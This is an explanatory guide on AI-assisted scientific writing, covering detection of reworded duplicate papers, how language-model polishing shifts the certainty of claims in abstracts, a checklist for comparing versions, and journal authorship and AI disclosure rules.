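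This is good evidence that it can be done in an afternoon with ordinary tools, but three manuscripts are too few to estimate how often it works. The researchers also don't suggest that their manuscripts would have got past a responsible journal's editors and reviewers.

The study doesn't show that anyone used AI on the 411 papers. Nobody ran them through a detector or asked their authors. The researchers accept that some authors may have honestly failed to notice an earlier paper, and that whoever published first on each topic did nothing wrong. Many of the repeats went to journals at nearly the same time, so their authors can't have reworded each other's published work, although they could have worked from a shared template. The researchers suspect paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts and sell places on the author list, and see no other plausible explanation for the surge as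 a whole. They may well be right, but ready-made statistical code and a public dataset could produce a lot of repetition even if everyone wrote their own sentences.

The list of topics was also weighted towards ones the researchers already associated with paper mills, so the 411 papers are not a representative sample of NHANES research, let alone of medicine.

The repetition does harm no matter who wrote the words. Maupin and colleagues found three papers reporting that people with low blood vitamin D were more often depressed. A more careful analysis of NHANES data found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total, while the more careful one had 2.

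The rules have a gap here too. COPE's guidance on redundant publication deals with authors who submit the same work twice. If a paper mill sells two versions of one manuscript to two sets of customers, the listed authors differ, and an editor checking for shared authors will find none.

### Searching by meaning

An editor can compare a suspicious abstract with its source only after someone has found the source. Matching by meaning is the obvious next step after counting runs of shared words. A program converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then looks for passages whose numbers are close. In principle this works even when two texts share no words. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing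 what you seek to do".

PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text analysis, has tested the idea twice. For the first test, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) built about 78,000 pairs of research papers, described in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*. In most pairs, a language model had replaced paragraphs in one paper with paraphrases from the other, and the programs had to find these paraphrases. The best embedding method found 82% of the plagiarised text, while an older program that matched runs of words found 8%.

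But 42% of the text that the embedding method flagged was not plagiarised. Two papers on the same narrow subject are similar in meaning even if neither is plagiarised, and the test deliberately included such pairs. Two of the other embedding methods were more likely to flag an unplagiarised paragraph that a model had reworded than a plagiarised one. The results also didn't carry over well to a set of documents from 2012, where the best embedding method found only 45% of the plagiarism, while 99% of what the old word-matching program flagged was plagiarised.

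The second test was closer to an editor's problem, because the programs had to find the sources in a collection of 100,000 papers. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, used language models to merge two to four real papers into each of 200 fake ones. These were the shares of the true sources that different methods put among their first ten suggestions:

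| Method | Sources in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Best entry, combining word search and embeddings | 85% |
| Ordinary word search, giving more weight to rare words | 58% |
| Embeddings alone | 45% |
| Matching numbers alone | 17% |

Ordinary word search beat embeddings on text that a model had paraphrased, probably because technical terms have no good synonyms. The beetroot paraphrase shares no five-word run with the original, but it still contains "beetroot", "nitrate", "systolic" and "mmHg", and few papers contain all four. The winning team also did best when it searched with one sentence at a time, which is encouraging for anyone who has only an abstract to search with.

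These results call for caution because the fake papers were full-length, and the organisers had selected them partly because they still contained traces of their sources. About two-thirds drew on physics and very few on biology. All were plagiarised, so the test measured how well a program finds a source, not how often it would wrongly flag an honest author's paper. On a second set of 543 fake papers that had not been selected for such traces, the best of the programs the organisers could rerun ranked 80% of the sources in its top ten.

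Maiti and colleagues attempted the more ambitious task of recovering the original term behind a tortured phrase. Given the right source document, their program restored 23.67% of the terms in 300 sentence pairs, whereas a language model without the source restored none. In a separate test on 50 pairs of documents, the similarity scores between reworded sentences and their originals ranged from 0.35 to 0.55. The program accepted a match only above 0.45, so it would have rejected some real copies. Maiti and colleagues argue that a link to a source is more useful than a probability alone because a person can check it, and that holds even for a program that misses many copies.

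### What an editor can compare

Once an editor has two papers in front of her, she can compare things that rewording doesn't change:

| What to compare | A match that suggests copying | An innocent reason for a match |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | The same 212 adults, clinic and dates | The data are public |
| Variables | The same unusual definition of "daily" juice | The definition is standard in the field |
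| Results | The same figures, including a rounding error | Both teams ran the same standard analysis on the same data |
| Order of argument | The same points in the same order, including an odd aside | The journal prescribes the structure |
| References | The same works, with the same wrong page number | Everyone in a small field cites the same papers |

Shared mistakes and oddities are the most useful evidence of copying, because two teams are unlikely to arrive at them separately. Most of them will be in the body of the paper. Nearly every abstract runs from background to conclusion, so a shared order of points is weak evidence.

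Language models rarely change numbers when paraphrasing, as Greiner-Petter and colleagues noticed in the 2026 competition, so matching numbers are good confirmation once the editor has found a possible source. An abstract with different numbers may still be a rewrite, since a dishonest author can alter them, as the researchers did in the three test manuscripts made from NHANES papers.

Those manuscripts also show why the references are worth checking. Similarity reports often leave out the bibliography because legitimate papers cite the same works. Including it raised the similarity score by 11 percentage points for each of the two manuscripts that kept their old references, and by 2 points for the one with updated references.

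Two teams using a public dataset such as NHANES can choose the same variables and get the same results without seeing each other's papers. An editor must then rely mainly on the order of the argument and the references to judge whether the second paper was copied. If those differ, the second team may have worked honestly, and the editor must still decide whether its paper adds anything to the first.

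## Checking that the rewritten abstract still says the same thing

An author can own every sentence of an abstract, owe nobody a citation and still misreport the study by having a model polish it. Suppose the physiologist asks a chatbot to make the beetroot sentence punchier and gets this:

> Daily beetroot juice lowers systolic pressure by 4 mmHg through higher nitrate intake.

The new sentence has 13 words instead of 28, and it makes a different claim:

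- "Was associated with" has become "lowers", which turns an association into a cause.
- Both hedges, "about" and "may", have gone.
- The observational design, the 212 adults and the eight weeks have all gone. The sentence now seems to apply to anyone who drinks the juice.

This is meaning drift, an unintended change in what a text claims when it is reworded. The physiologist didn't decide to exaggerate. The new version still mentions the juice, the 4 and the nitrate, so if she only skims it for mistakes, she will recognise her study and miss the change.

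*Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) offers a useful test for drift, which is to look for a situation that the original allows and the rewrite rules out. If the people who drank the juice also exercised more, and the exercise explained their lower blood pressure, the original sentence would still be true but the rewrite would be false. The physiologist can apply this test without knowing how much anyone exercised.

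Overstatement also tends to spread. Kaliutau cites a 2014 study of news stories about correlational health research. When the university's press release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Those figures are for press releases, but abstracts probably have a similar effect.

### How often models change the strength of a claim

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to paraphrase 397 one-sentence scientific findings. Another model then judged which sentence in each pair expressed more certainty, without knowing which was the original. On average, about half of the paraphrases differed from the original in certainty (37.5% to 64%, depending on the model), and just over a quarter of all paraphrases were more certain.

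These percentages are somewhat rough because they include slight differences and because people disagree about certainty too. When 129 people judged a sample of the pairs, the judge model matched their average view better than a typical individual did, but the people agreed little with one another.

Cautious sentences like the beetroot one fared worst. Across paraphrases and newspaper-style rewrites, four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the least certain findings more certain. Human writers do this too, though apparently less. In human-written news stories about the same findings, certainty differed from the original 23.9% of the time, compared with 44% to 75% for the models' news versions. Belem and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the journalists may have had other information.

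Most of the five models were small, and larger ones did not solve the problem. In news rewriting, the share of changed findings fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with the larger Claude Opus 4.7. In paraphrases of radiology reports, it fell only slightly, from 29.1% to 27.4%.

Belem and colleagues also tested whole texts, including 500 abstracts from five disciplines, with tasks that included summarising. Between 15% and 25% of the claims in the abstracts changed in certainty, and certainty increased 3 to 11 times as often as it decreased. At that rate, an abstract with six claims would have about one altered. This is early evidence, because they haven't checked the whole-text measure against human readers as they did for single sentences.

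It is unclear why models do this. When the researchers asked the models about each finding, the answers had almost no relation to whether the rewrite made the finding sound more or less certain. This is evidence against the idea that a model strengthens claims it already "believes". The models may have learned the habits of science journalism, or their training may have rewarded answers that sound decisive.

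### The request makes a difference

In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) wrote three cautious paragraphs around invented data and asked two OpenAI models to make each one "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". GPT-4o-mini revised each paragraph ten times and GPT-5.2 five times. A script counted a revision as drifting if it had a number that wasn't in the data, more promotional words than the original, or fewer hedges.

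All 45 revisions drifted from the original abstracts. GPT-4o-mini added 54 promotional words in total, while GPT-5.2 added only 2. But GPT-5.2 removed 55 hedges over 15 revisions, an average of more than three per revision.

The researchers repeated the test with stricter instructions to keep to the supplied evidence. Drift fell to 63% of revisions for GPT-4o-mini and 60% for GPT-5.2, and neither model added any promotional words. The instructions helped more than is clear from these percentages, because lost hedges fell from 96 to 29 for one model and from 55 to 11 for the other. Still, losing one hedge matters in the beetroot sentence, which has only two.

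Jha and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and its 45 revisions came from only three paragraphs. They counted any net loss of listed hedges as drift, however trivial. The request also used the word "compelling", which encourages a model to strengthen the claims. The experiment is good evidence that authors shouldn't use such a request on an abstract, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a plain request to fix the grammar.

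*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* reports more reassuring results for plain polishing by newer models, at least about weakened claims. It used paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked only to polish, the models weakened or narrowed 3% to 11% of the authors' claims. They almost never retracted one, even after three rounds.

When asked to make a paragraph hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%. GPT-6-astra retracted claims just as often when the request was for a "scientifically accurate" paragraph and didn't mention reviewers.

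Some of those retractions improved the text. Two PhD students checked a sample of GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers, and both classed 18 of them as retractions. They agreed that 13 of the 18 were warranted and that one was unnecessary. The cautious phrases that models added were less useful. The students judged 60 of these phrases, mostly from GPT-6-astra, and agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information.

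A rewrite can understate a study's findings as well as overstate them. If a model changed the beetroot sentence to "these data do not establish any relationship between beetroot juice and blood pressure", that would also misreport the study, because the researchers did find an association. A model given only one paragraph can't check whether the rest of the paper supports a claim, so it may delete a sound conclusion as readily as an inflated one.

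In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026), four language-processing researchers, rather than a model, compared 282 altered scientific claims with the originals. Some claims had been fully rewritten, while others had just one word added. The researchers judged 81.8% of the altered claims consistent with the original, but only 74.5% when the request was to impress reviewers. They often disagreed about which claims had changed in meaning, so some cases of drift are probably a matter of opinion.

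A stricter prompt is worth using, such as the one in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), which includes the rule "Claim strength is frozen". Under this rule, the model must keep every number, hedge and claim of novelty exactly as written, and must never turn an attempt into an achievement. It may still change other wording, transitions and the order of sentences within a paragraph. The paper presents these rules as instructions, with no guarantee that a model will follow them.

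Belem and colleagues had limited success with similar instructions. When they told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the certainty unchanged, the share of paraphrases that changed in certainty fell only from 50.6% to 40.1%. The main benefit was that increases in certainty no longer outnumbered decreases. That helps across a whole literature, but an author with one abstract still has a sizeable chance that a claim will become more or less certain.

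### Fewer hedges in machine-learning abstracts

If many authors polish their abstracts this way, published abstracts should contain fewer hedges, and they do at four machine-learning and language-processing conferences. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared 16,754 papers from before ChatGPT's release with 28,192 from after it. The combined rate of ten hedges, such as "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The rate of assertive words, such as "demonstrate" and "outperform", hardly changed.

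The average abstract in this collection has 177 words, so hedges fell from about one for every three abstracts to one for every four. At least two-thirds of the earlier abstracts must have had none of the ten words to remove.

Jang and colleagues think language models are a likely cause. They argue that if researchers had simply become bolder, assertive words should have become more common as hedges became rarer. This argument is reasonable but not strong, because an author who changes "may improve" to "improves" removes a hedge without adding any of the assertive words on the list, and people were making that edit long before chatbots.

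Papers also grew by nearly half between the two periods, from about 9,400 words to 13,900, while abstracts stayed the same length, so authors could have cut words like "may" to save space. Research topics shifted as well, and some results may have been firmer. Two of the conferences appear only in the later period, but this can't fully explain the decline, because hedging also fell within NeurIPS (by 31.1%) and ICLR (by 20.7%).

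A comparison of two periods also can't show whether the decline began before ChatGPT. More importantly, it doesn't separate the papers whose authors used a model from the rest. To find out whether the authors or the model removed the hedges, researchers would need drafts from before and after AI rewriting. They would also need the results that the claims describe, to tell whether removing a "may" was a mistake or a correction.

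### Eleven kinds of change

Hedges are easy to count, but a rewrite can alter an abstract in many other ways. The supplement to *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, a paper by Kazuki Nakajima and Takayuki Mizuno that is mainly about detectors, lists them in full, including the changes mentioned earlier. Nakajima and a research assistant separately compared 80 rewrites of 40 abstracts, half by GPT-5 and half by Llama 4 Maverick, with the originals and noted the changes that kept recurring.

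| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Removed hedges | "Weakly" disappears from the description of an increase |
| Added or altered content | A finding about Eurasians becomes one about "Europeans and East Asians" |
| Dropped details | The name of a laboratory method disappears |
| Added significance | A new closing clause claims wider importance |
| Added background | "The hippocampus" gains an explanation of what it does |
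| Undefined abbreviation | "MnSOD" appears without its full name |
| Changed notation | "mA/cm2" becomes "mA cm⁻²" |
| Reorganised structure | The main conclusion moves to the start |
| Changed person or voice | A first-person report becomes "measurements were conducted" |
| Formulaic phrases | Cancer becomes "a complex and multifaceted disease" |
| References to the text itself | The abstract describes itself as "this perspective" |

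A rewrite is most likely to change what a study claims when it removes hedges, alters content, drops details or adds significance. An author who searched only for "may" and "might" would miss the change in the "weakly" example. Most other changes affect only style, although added background can be wrong.

Only three of the eleven kinds of change appeared in both readers' notes: undefined abbreviations, changed notation and dropped details. Even someone reading closely for changes can miss whole categories of them, which is a good reason to work from a list.

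The readers didn't rate how faithful each rewrite was or count how often each kind of content change occurred, but Nakajima and Mizuno ran automatic measures on nearly 92,000 rewrites by 23 models. For abstracts that contained numbers, an average of roughly 63% to 86% of the numbers reappeared in the rewrite, depending on the model. The range rises to between 75% and 90% if the abstracts without numbers, about a third of the total, are counted as perfect.

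For every model, at least half of the rewrites kept all the numbers from the original abstract. The measure is also strict, because 0.37 rewritten as 37% counts as lost. The models changed the text much more than polishing would, since they first reduced each abstract to bullet points and then expanded those into a new abstract. An author who asks for grammar corrections should lose far fewer numbers.

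Scores for similarity in meaning averaged about 0.90 or higher for every model, but a high score does not rule out these losses or a missing "may".

A model can also shift the emphasis of an abstract without getting any one sentence wrong. *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (Cheng, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) examined abstracts that a tool based on GPT-3.5 wrote from the full text of 30 papers. Three of the 30 had wrong conclusions. In the format with four headings, the tool used 72 words for conclusions and 59 for results, compared with 41 and 85 in the human-written abstracts. The tool was writing from scratch rather than rewriting, and its model is now very old, so the error rate is mainly of historical interest. The balance between results and conclusions is still worth checking after any heavy rewrite.

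### Why a second model can miss the change

The obvious shortcut is to ask another model whether both versions mean the same thing. Kaliutau tested how well this works by deliberately changing a word or phrase in each of 80 short passages to alter the claim, for example from "some streams" to "all streams" or from "roughly" to "exactly". Half of the edits changed how possible or necessary something was, and the rest changed a frequency, a quantity or a degree of precision.

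Four models then compared each altered passage with the original under three conditions:

1. The planted edit was the only difference.
2. Another model had also reworded the rest of the passage, keeping the altered sentence exactly as it was.
3. The passage was the same as in the second condition, but the prompt included a checklist. It told the judging model to check every factual statement, qualification, negation and causal claim, as well as possibility, frequency and scope, and to reject any change in certainty.

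The right answer was always to reject the passage. These are the numbers of passages that each model wrongly approved:

| Judging model | Only the edit | Rest reworded | Rest reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

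Among passages with a usable answer in both conditions, rewording the surrounding text raised wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. The checklist then cut them by 24 to 76 points.

A heavy AI rewrite changes every sentence of an abstract, so a single word that alters the meaning is probably harder to notice than it would be if the rest of the text were identical.

Sometimes a model identified the change and approved the passage anyway. One edit changed "often" to "always" in a passage that began "We often mistake familiarity for understanding". DeepSeek rejected the edited passage when this was the only difference. When the rest was reworded too, it approved the passage and described the change as minor. With the checklist, it rejected the same reworded text. So part of the problem is that "the same meaning" is a vague standard, and a model may apply it as "the same general message".

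The experiment has several limits. The passages were general prose instead of abstracts, one annotator selected the edits, and a single model did all the rewording. The judges were also fairly small or cheap models, and the strongest models may do better.

A review of 24 of the reworded passages found that the rewording may have introduced a change of meaning besides the planted one in 20. This makes the wrong approvals look worse, since the judges had more than one reason to reject. But the checklist may sometimes have worked by exposing one of these other changes instead.

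It's also unclear how often the checklist would reject a faithful paraphrase, because the experiment didn't include any. The closest cases were control passages that differed only in their heading, and GLM wrongly rejected 8 of 77 of them when using the checklist. An author who uses such a checklist can expect some false alarms, which are usually quick to dismiss.

A second model can also check the abstract against the paper's tables and figures. Wu and colleagues tested 11 models on this task and found that ordinary polishing of a claim made little difference to the models' accuracy. However, rewriting a claim in a cautious tone made nearly all of them more likely to label it supported, even when the evidence contradicted it. A second model is therefore useful for finding problems, but a check that finds none is only weak evidence that the abstract is accurate.

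### Comparing the two versions

The author knows the study, so she is the best person to check the rewrite. Reading the new version on its own won't do, because a fluent sentence gives no hint of what is missing. A better procedure takes perhaps ten minutes:

1. Keep the draft from before any AI rewriting, and compare every later version with that one. When Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase radiology findings repeatedly, 20% were more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.
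2. Put the old and new versions side by side, sentence by sentence. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends having the model show the original text, its suggested revision and its reason for each change. This helps, but the author should copy the original from her own file in case the model misquotes it.
3. Mark every number in both versions. Then check the numbers against the body of the paper, since the old abstract may have been wrong too.
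4. Go through the population, design, causal verbs, hedges, scope and limitations one at a time.
5. For each difference, ask whether one version allows a situation that the other rules out. If so, the meaning has changed.
6. Put the original words back by hand. Asking the model for another version means checking the whole abstract again.

Comparing the rewritten abstract with the earlier draft is hardest for the researchers who gain most from polishing, because someone who needs help with English may not see much difference between "may reflect" and "reflects", and conventions for hedging vary between languages. A co-author with stronger English can make the comparison instead. Editors seldom have the earlier draft, so they can usually only compare the abstract with the paper.

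Here is the check on the beetroot sentence:

| Compare | Original | Rewrite | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 212, about 4, eight | 4 | Restore the 212 and the eight weeks |
| Population | Adults in the study | None given | Restore "adults" |
| Design | Observational | None given | Restore "observational study" |
| Causal verbs | "Was associated with" | "Lowers" | Restore the original, since the study was observational |
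| Hedges | "About", "may" | None | Restore "about" and mark the nitrate explanation as a guess |
| Scope | These adults at eight weeks | Anyone at any time | Use the past tense and give the duration |
| Limitations | The word "observational" | None | Restoring the design covers this |

With these repairs, the sentence might become:

> In an observational study of 212 adults, daily beetroot juice was associated with about 4 mmHg lower systolic pressure at eight weeks, possibly because of higher nitrate intake.

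This version opens with the juice, as the chatbot's did, and keeps everything the original claimed. It is the same length as the original, 28 words, so the physiologist may reasonably decide to keep her own sentence.

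## Authorship rules and what journals ask authors to declare

The physiologist can submit her reworded abstract once she has checked it against her draft. The journal will need confirmation that she is an author of the paper, and its editors will probably ask what she used AI for. Claiming authorship is easier than many researchers fear, but what she has to declare depends on the journal.

### Why a model can't be an author

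Many medical journals use ICMJE's definition of an author. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* lists four criteria, and a person must meet all of them:

1. She contributed substantially to designing the study, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. She drafted the work, or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. She approved the final version.
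4. She agreed to be accountable for the whole work, so that someone will investigate and resolve any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The chatbot that reworded the beetroot abstract had no part in the study, so it doesn't meet the authorship criterion on contribution. For the same reason, ICMJE doesn't count people as authors if they only edit the language, proofread or help with the writing. They go in the acknowledgments instead.

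A model that had also analysed the blood pressure readings would be a harder case, because it would arguably have contributed to the analysis and, if it then wrote the abstract, drafted part of the work. Whether it could approve the paper is more doubtful. *Generative AI policies for journals*, which the publisher Elsevier updated in June 2026, treats approving a paper and agreeing to submit it as things only humans can do, even though a chatbot will write a statement of approval if asked.

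ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. For example, if a reader asks three years after publication why the abstract gives 4 mmHg and the results table gives 3, an author has to find the records, answer the reader and, if necessary, correct the paper.

COPE took the same position in its February 2023 statement, *Authorship and AI tools*, and added legal reasons. An AI tool is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. COPE holds the human authors fully responsible for the manuscript, including any part an AI tool produced.

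### Why the physiologist still can

The physiologist designed the study and interpreted the data. The criterion on drafting applies to the whole paper, and an author can meet it by either drafting or critically reviewing the work, so a reworded abstract hardly weakens her claim to authorship. None of the four criteria requires an author to have chosen every word. Medical researchers have long used professional writers and thanked them in the acknowledgments.

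ICMJE also warns against using the criteria to exclude colleagues from authorship. Everyone who contributed substantially to the study should have the chance to take part in drafting, review and final approval. A language model can make taking part easier for a co-author who reads English much better than she writes it.

The criterion on approval is easier to break by accident. If the physiologist's co-authors approve the paper on Monday and she has a chatbot tighten the abstract on Tuesday, they have not approved the version the journal receives, so she needs to send it round again.

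Of the authorship criteria, heavy rewriting most weakens the claim to have drafted or critically reviewed the text. ICMJE sets no limit on how much of the wording a model may supply. If the model only corrected a researcher's grammar, she drafted the abstract. If it paraphrased every sentence, she drafted an earlier version, and her authorship claim for the published one rests partly on critical review. If it composed the abstract from a results table, her claim rests on review alone.

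Critical review surely means comparing the text with the study, rather than reading it for flow. An author who pastes in a model's paraphrase without reading it has neither drafted nor reviewed the published abstract. Her work on the rest of the paper may still qualify her for authorship, but she has agreed to answer for text she hasn't read. The problem is therefore the missing review, whatever percentage of the words the model changed.

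JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals, defines "AI plagiarism" as authors taking credit for statements that AI generated. This is stricter than the US federal definition of plagiarism, which covers only "another person's" work and so would not include a sentence that a chatbot composed without copying anyone. Disclosure probably avoids AI plagiarism under JMIR's definition, because an author who says that a model wrote a sentence isn't claiming credit for it.

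### From bans to disclosure

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, wrote that authors could not use text from ChatGPT or any other AI tool. He compared breaking this rule to plagiarism or altering images, according to *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide by Manusights, a company that checks manuscripts before submission.

*Nature* let authors use language models as long as they were open about it. The Verge Today's *Chatgpt author scientific papers springer nature ban* quotes *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, on the need for clarity about how authors put a paper together. It also reports that a leading machine-learning conference had banned the use of AI to write papers but allowed authors to "polish" and "edit" their own work with it. Editors have been trying to separate polishing from drafting since they first made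 rules about these tools.

ICMJE published its first text on AI in May 2023. MDedge's *Is ChatGPT a friend or foe of medical publishing?* reported that researchers could use chatbots to write and revise manuscripts if they disclosed how, but could not list chatbots as authors. *Science* lifted its ban that November and instead required authors to note their use of AI in both the cover letter and the acknowledgments, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*.

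In January 2024, ICMJE added guidance on how to acknowledge AI help. In January 2026, it put the rules for authors, reviewers and editors together in a new Section V and revised its guidance on scientific misconduct.

The ban on AI authors is now well settled in publishing. Manusights checked 49 policies and found none that allows them.

### What ICMJE asks authors to declare

ICMJE tells journals to require authors to disclose at submission whether they used AI to produce the work. Authors who did should describe how they used it in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the paper. In Section V, ICMJE also asks them to name the tool and its purpose.

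Where authors should disclose AI use depends on what the AI did. Help with writing goes in the acknowledgments, while data collection, analysis and figure generation go in the methods section. Readers need to know what carried out an analysis in order to judge it. Help with wording doesn't change the data, so it is acknowledged as a copy editor's help would be. In its 2023 statement, however, COPE asks authors to describe all AI use in the methods or a similar section.

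If the physiologist uses a chatbot to polish her abstract, she reports this in the acknowledgments. If she also used one to classify participants as daily juice drinkers from their food diaries, she describes that in the methods, because the 4 mmHg figure depends on the classification.

When a researcher gives a model her results table and asks for an abstract, the model helps with the writing but also selects which result comes first and which results to leave out. ICMJE doesn't discuss this case. Disclosing in the acknowledgments that the model selected the results would at least inform readers.

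ICMJE does not clearly exempt polishing from disclosure. ICMJE's *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* calls spell-checking and grammar correction generally acceptable and asks editors to consider generated content in the context of the work. But the same passage tells authors to disclose whether and how they used AI. Read strictly, this applies even to an author who used a chatbot only to correct minor grammar errors.

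According to Section V, nondisclosure may require corrective action, and journals may treat it as misconduct in some circumstances. The section gives no examples of these.

### How the rules differ

Every journal and society in the table below allows authors to polish their writing with AI. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) and its companion page, *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*, give the publisher's rules. The American Association for Cancer Research, or AACR (2025), added a rule on AI to its guidelines for meeting abstracts. Enago's *American Association for Cancer Research AI Guidelines* (2026), a page by an editing company, quotes the separate rule for AACR's journals. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) summarises the August update to the rules of the medical journal *JAMA*.

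| Rule and date | Must authors declare polishing? | Paraphrase and drafting | Where the statement goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Yes, read strictly | Editors judge generated content in context | Cover letter and acknowledgments |
| *JAMA*, August 2026 | Not for grammar and spelling checks | Declare; no AI drafting of opinion pieces or letters | Acknowledgments |
| *Science* journals, undated, after the November 2023 reversal | No, under the list of uses | Declare drafting and translation | Acknowledgments, with a note in the cover letter |
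| Springer Nature, August 2026 | Encouraged on one page, expected on the other | Declare, with human oversight | AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper |
| Elsevier, June 2026 | Not for basic grammar, spelling and punctuation checks | Declare substantive changes to structure | Separate section just before the references |
| AACR journals, as quoted in March 2026 | Yes | Describe new text in detail | Acknowledgments; also the cover letter for new text |
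| AACR meeting abstracts, new for 2026 | No | Declare new text | A sentence at the end of the abstract |

*JAMA* requires the most detailed statement. According to RheumNow, authors must give the software's name, version and manufacturer, the dates they used it, and what it did and where, and must accept responsibility for the result. The RheumNow article discloses that its author used AI to research and organise it. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) quotes the journals' reminder that authors are responsible for all their content, whether or not they used AI.

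*JAMA*'s exemption for grammar checks may not cover chatbots. Manusights interprets the rule as exempting basic checking tools but requiring authors to report any chatbot that helps with "content creation, revision, or formatting". An author who uses a chatbot only to fix grammar could fall under either part of the rule, so declaring the use is safer.

It is unclear whether *Science* wants authors to mention AI editing for clarity in the cover letter. According to Manusights, a list of uses exempts such editing, but under the general editorial policies authors should note any AI that helped with writing or presentation. The list has the same category names as the STM Association's classification, which counts significant rewriting as drafting. A heavy paraphrase therefore probably needs a declaration at *Science* too, although Manusights doesn't say so.

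Springer Nature sorts uses of AI by risk. Polishing the language is "green", meaning permitted, and the publisher says of disclosure only that it enhances trust. "Extensive copy editing or writing support" is "amber" and requires disclosure, human oversight and verification. The publisher forbids "red" uses, which include having AI generate conclusions and presenting them as human work.

Under the companion page's stricter guidance on polishing, authors should declare AI-assisted copy editing. One list on the page also includes prompts and dates of use among the details to declare. Springer Nature used to exempt AI copy editing from declaration, and the STM Association recommended the same exemption in 2023, so an author who follows older advice could easily fail to declare it.

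Elsevier requires authors to declare an AI tool when it makes "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization" of part of the text. *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (Zhang, 2026), an explanation on Elsevier's site, extends this requirement to substantive changes to content. Authors must also disclose AI translation and should have it checked by someone who knows both languages and the science. Elsevier makes an exception for AI features in specialist assistive technology that authors with disabilities use solely for accessibility.

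AACR lets researchers use a model to polish a meeting abstract without declaring it, but requires a declaration for the same edit when they submit the full paper to one of its journals. Other societies are stricter about meetings. The American Academy of Allergy, Asthma & Immunology (AAAAI), for example, tells authors submitting abstracts for its 2027 meeting to declare any use of generative AI in preparing them.

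A few venues forbid drafting with AI. The Society for Vascular Surgery's *Declaration of Generative AI in Scientific Writing* allows authors to use AI only to improve readability and language. *Declaration of generative AI in scientific writing*, from Karazin University in Ukraine, has nearly the same wording. Neither page is dated. Both titles include "declaration", so authors should expect to declare polishing there as well.

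### Three versions of the beetroot sentence

Much depends on the words "substantive", "extensive" and "new", which these publishers leave largely undefined. Suppose the physiologist, who writes in her second language, begins with this draft:

> In this observational study on 212 adults, the daily beetroot juice was associated to systolic pressure about 4 mmHg lower at eight weeks, what may reflect higher nitrate intake.

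#### Corrected grammar

She asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, and it makes four small changes:

> In this observational study of 212 adults, daily beetroot juice was associated with systolic pressure about 4 mmHg lower at eight weeks, which may reflect higher nitrate intake.

This is polishing by any definition. A suitable statement would be:

> We used Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) on 9 November 2026 to correct the grammar of the abstract. We checked every change and take full responsibility for the text.

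AACR's journals and AAAAI would require a statement like this, and Springer Nature's companion page and a strict reading of ICMJE also call for one. Elsevier, the list of uses at *Science* and AACR's meeting guidelines would not require it, and *JAMA*'s position is unclear. Cambridge University Press, in an undated rule, exempts basic language checking and the addition of single words or brief phrases. John Benjamins requires authors to declare editing in both the article and the accompanying letter.

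Researchers should declare what the chatbot did to their abstract rather than what they asked it to do. An essay experiment by Uluslu and colleagues showed that a chatbot asked to correct grammar can change much more than the text needs. If the changes go beyond grammar correction, the exemptions for grammar checks no longer apply.

#### A paraphrase

Here the chatbot has reworded and rearranged the whole sentence:

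> In this observational study of 212 people, adults who drank beetroot juice every day had systolic blood pressure about 4 mmHg lower at eight weeks, possibly because they took in more nitrate.

It keeps the physiologist's claims and adds none, but little of her phrasing is left. She could write:

> We used Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) on 9 November 2026 to reword and reorganise our own draft of the abstract. We compared the new version with our draft and our results, and take full responsibility for the text.

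Elsevier would require authors to declare that a language model rewrote the abstract, because the sentence structure has changed. *JAMA* would too, because a chatbot revised the text, and so would John Benjamins, which lists rewriting by name. Springer Nature would probably class the rewrite as extensive copy editing, and therefore amber. ICMJE, AACR's journals and AAAAI would want a statement, as they do for lighter edits.

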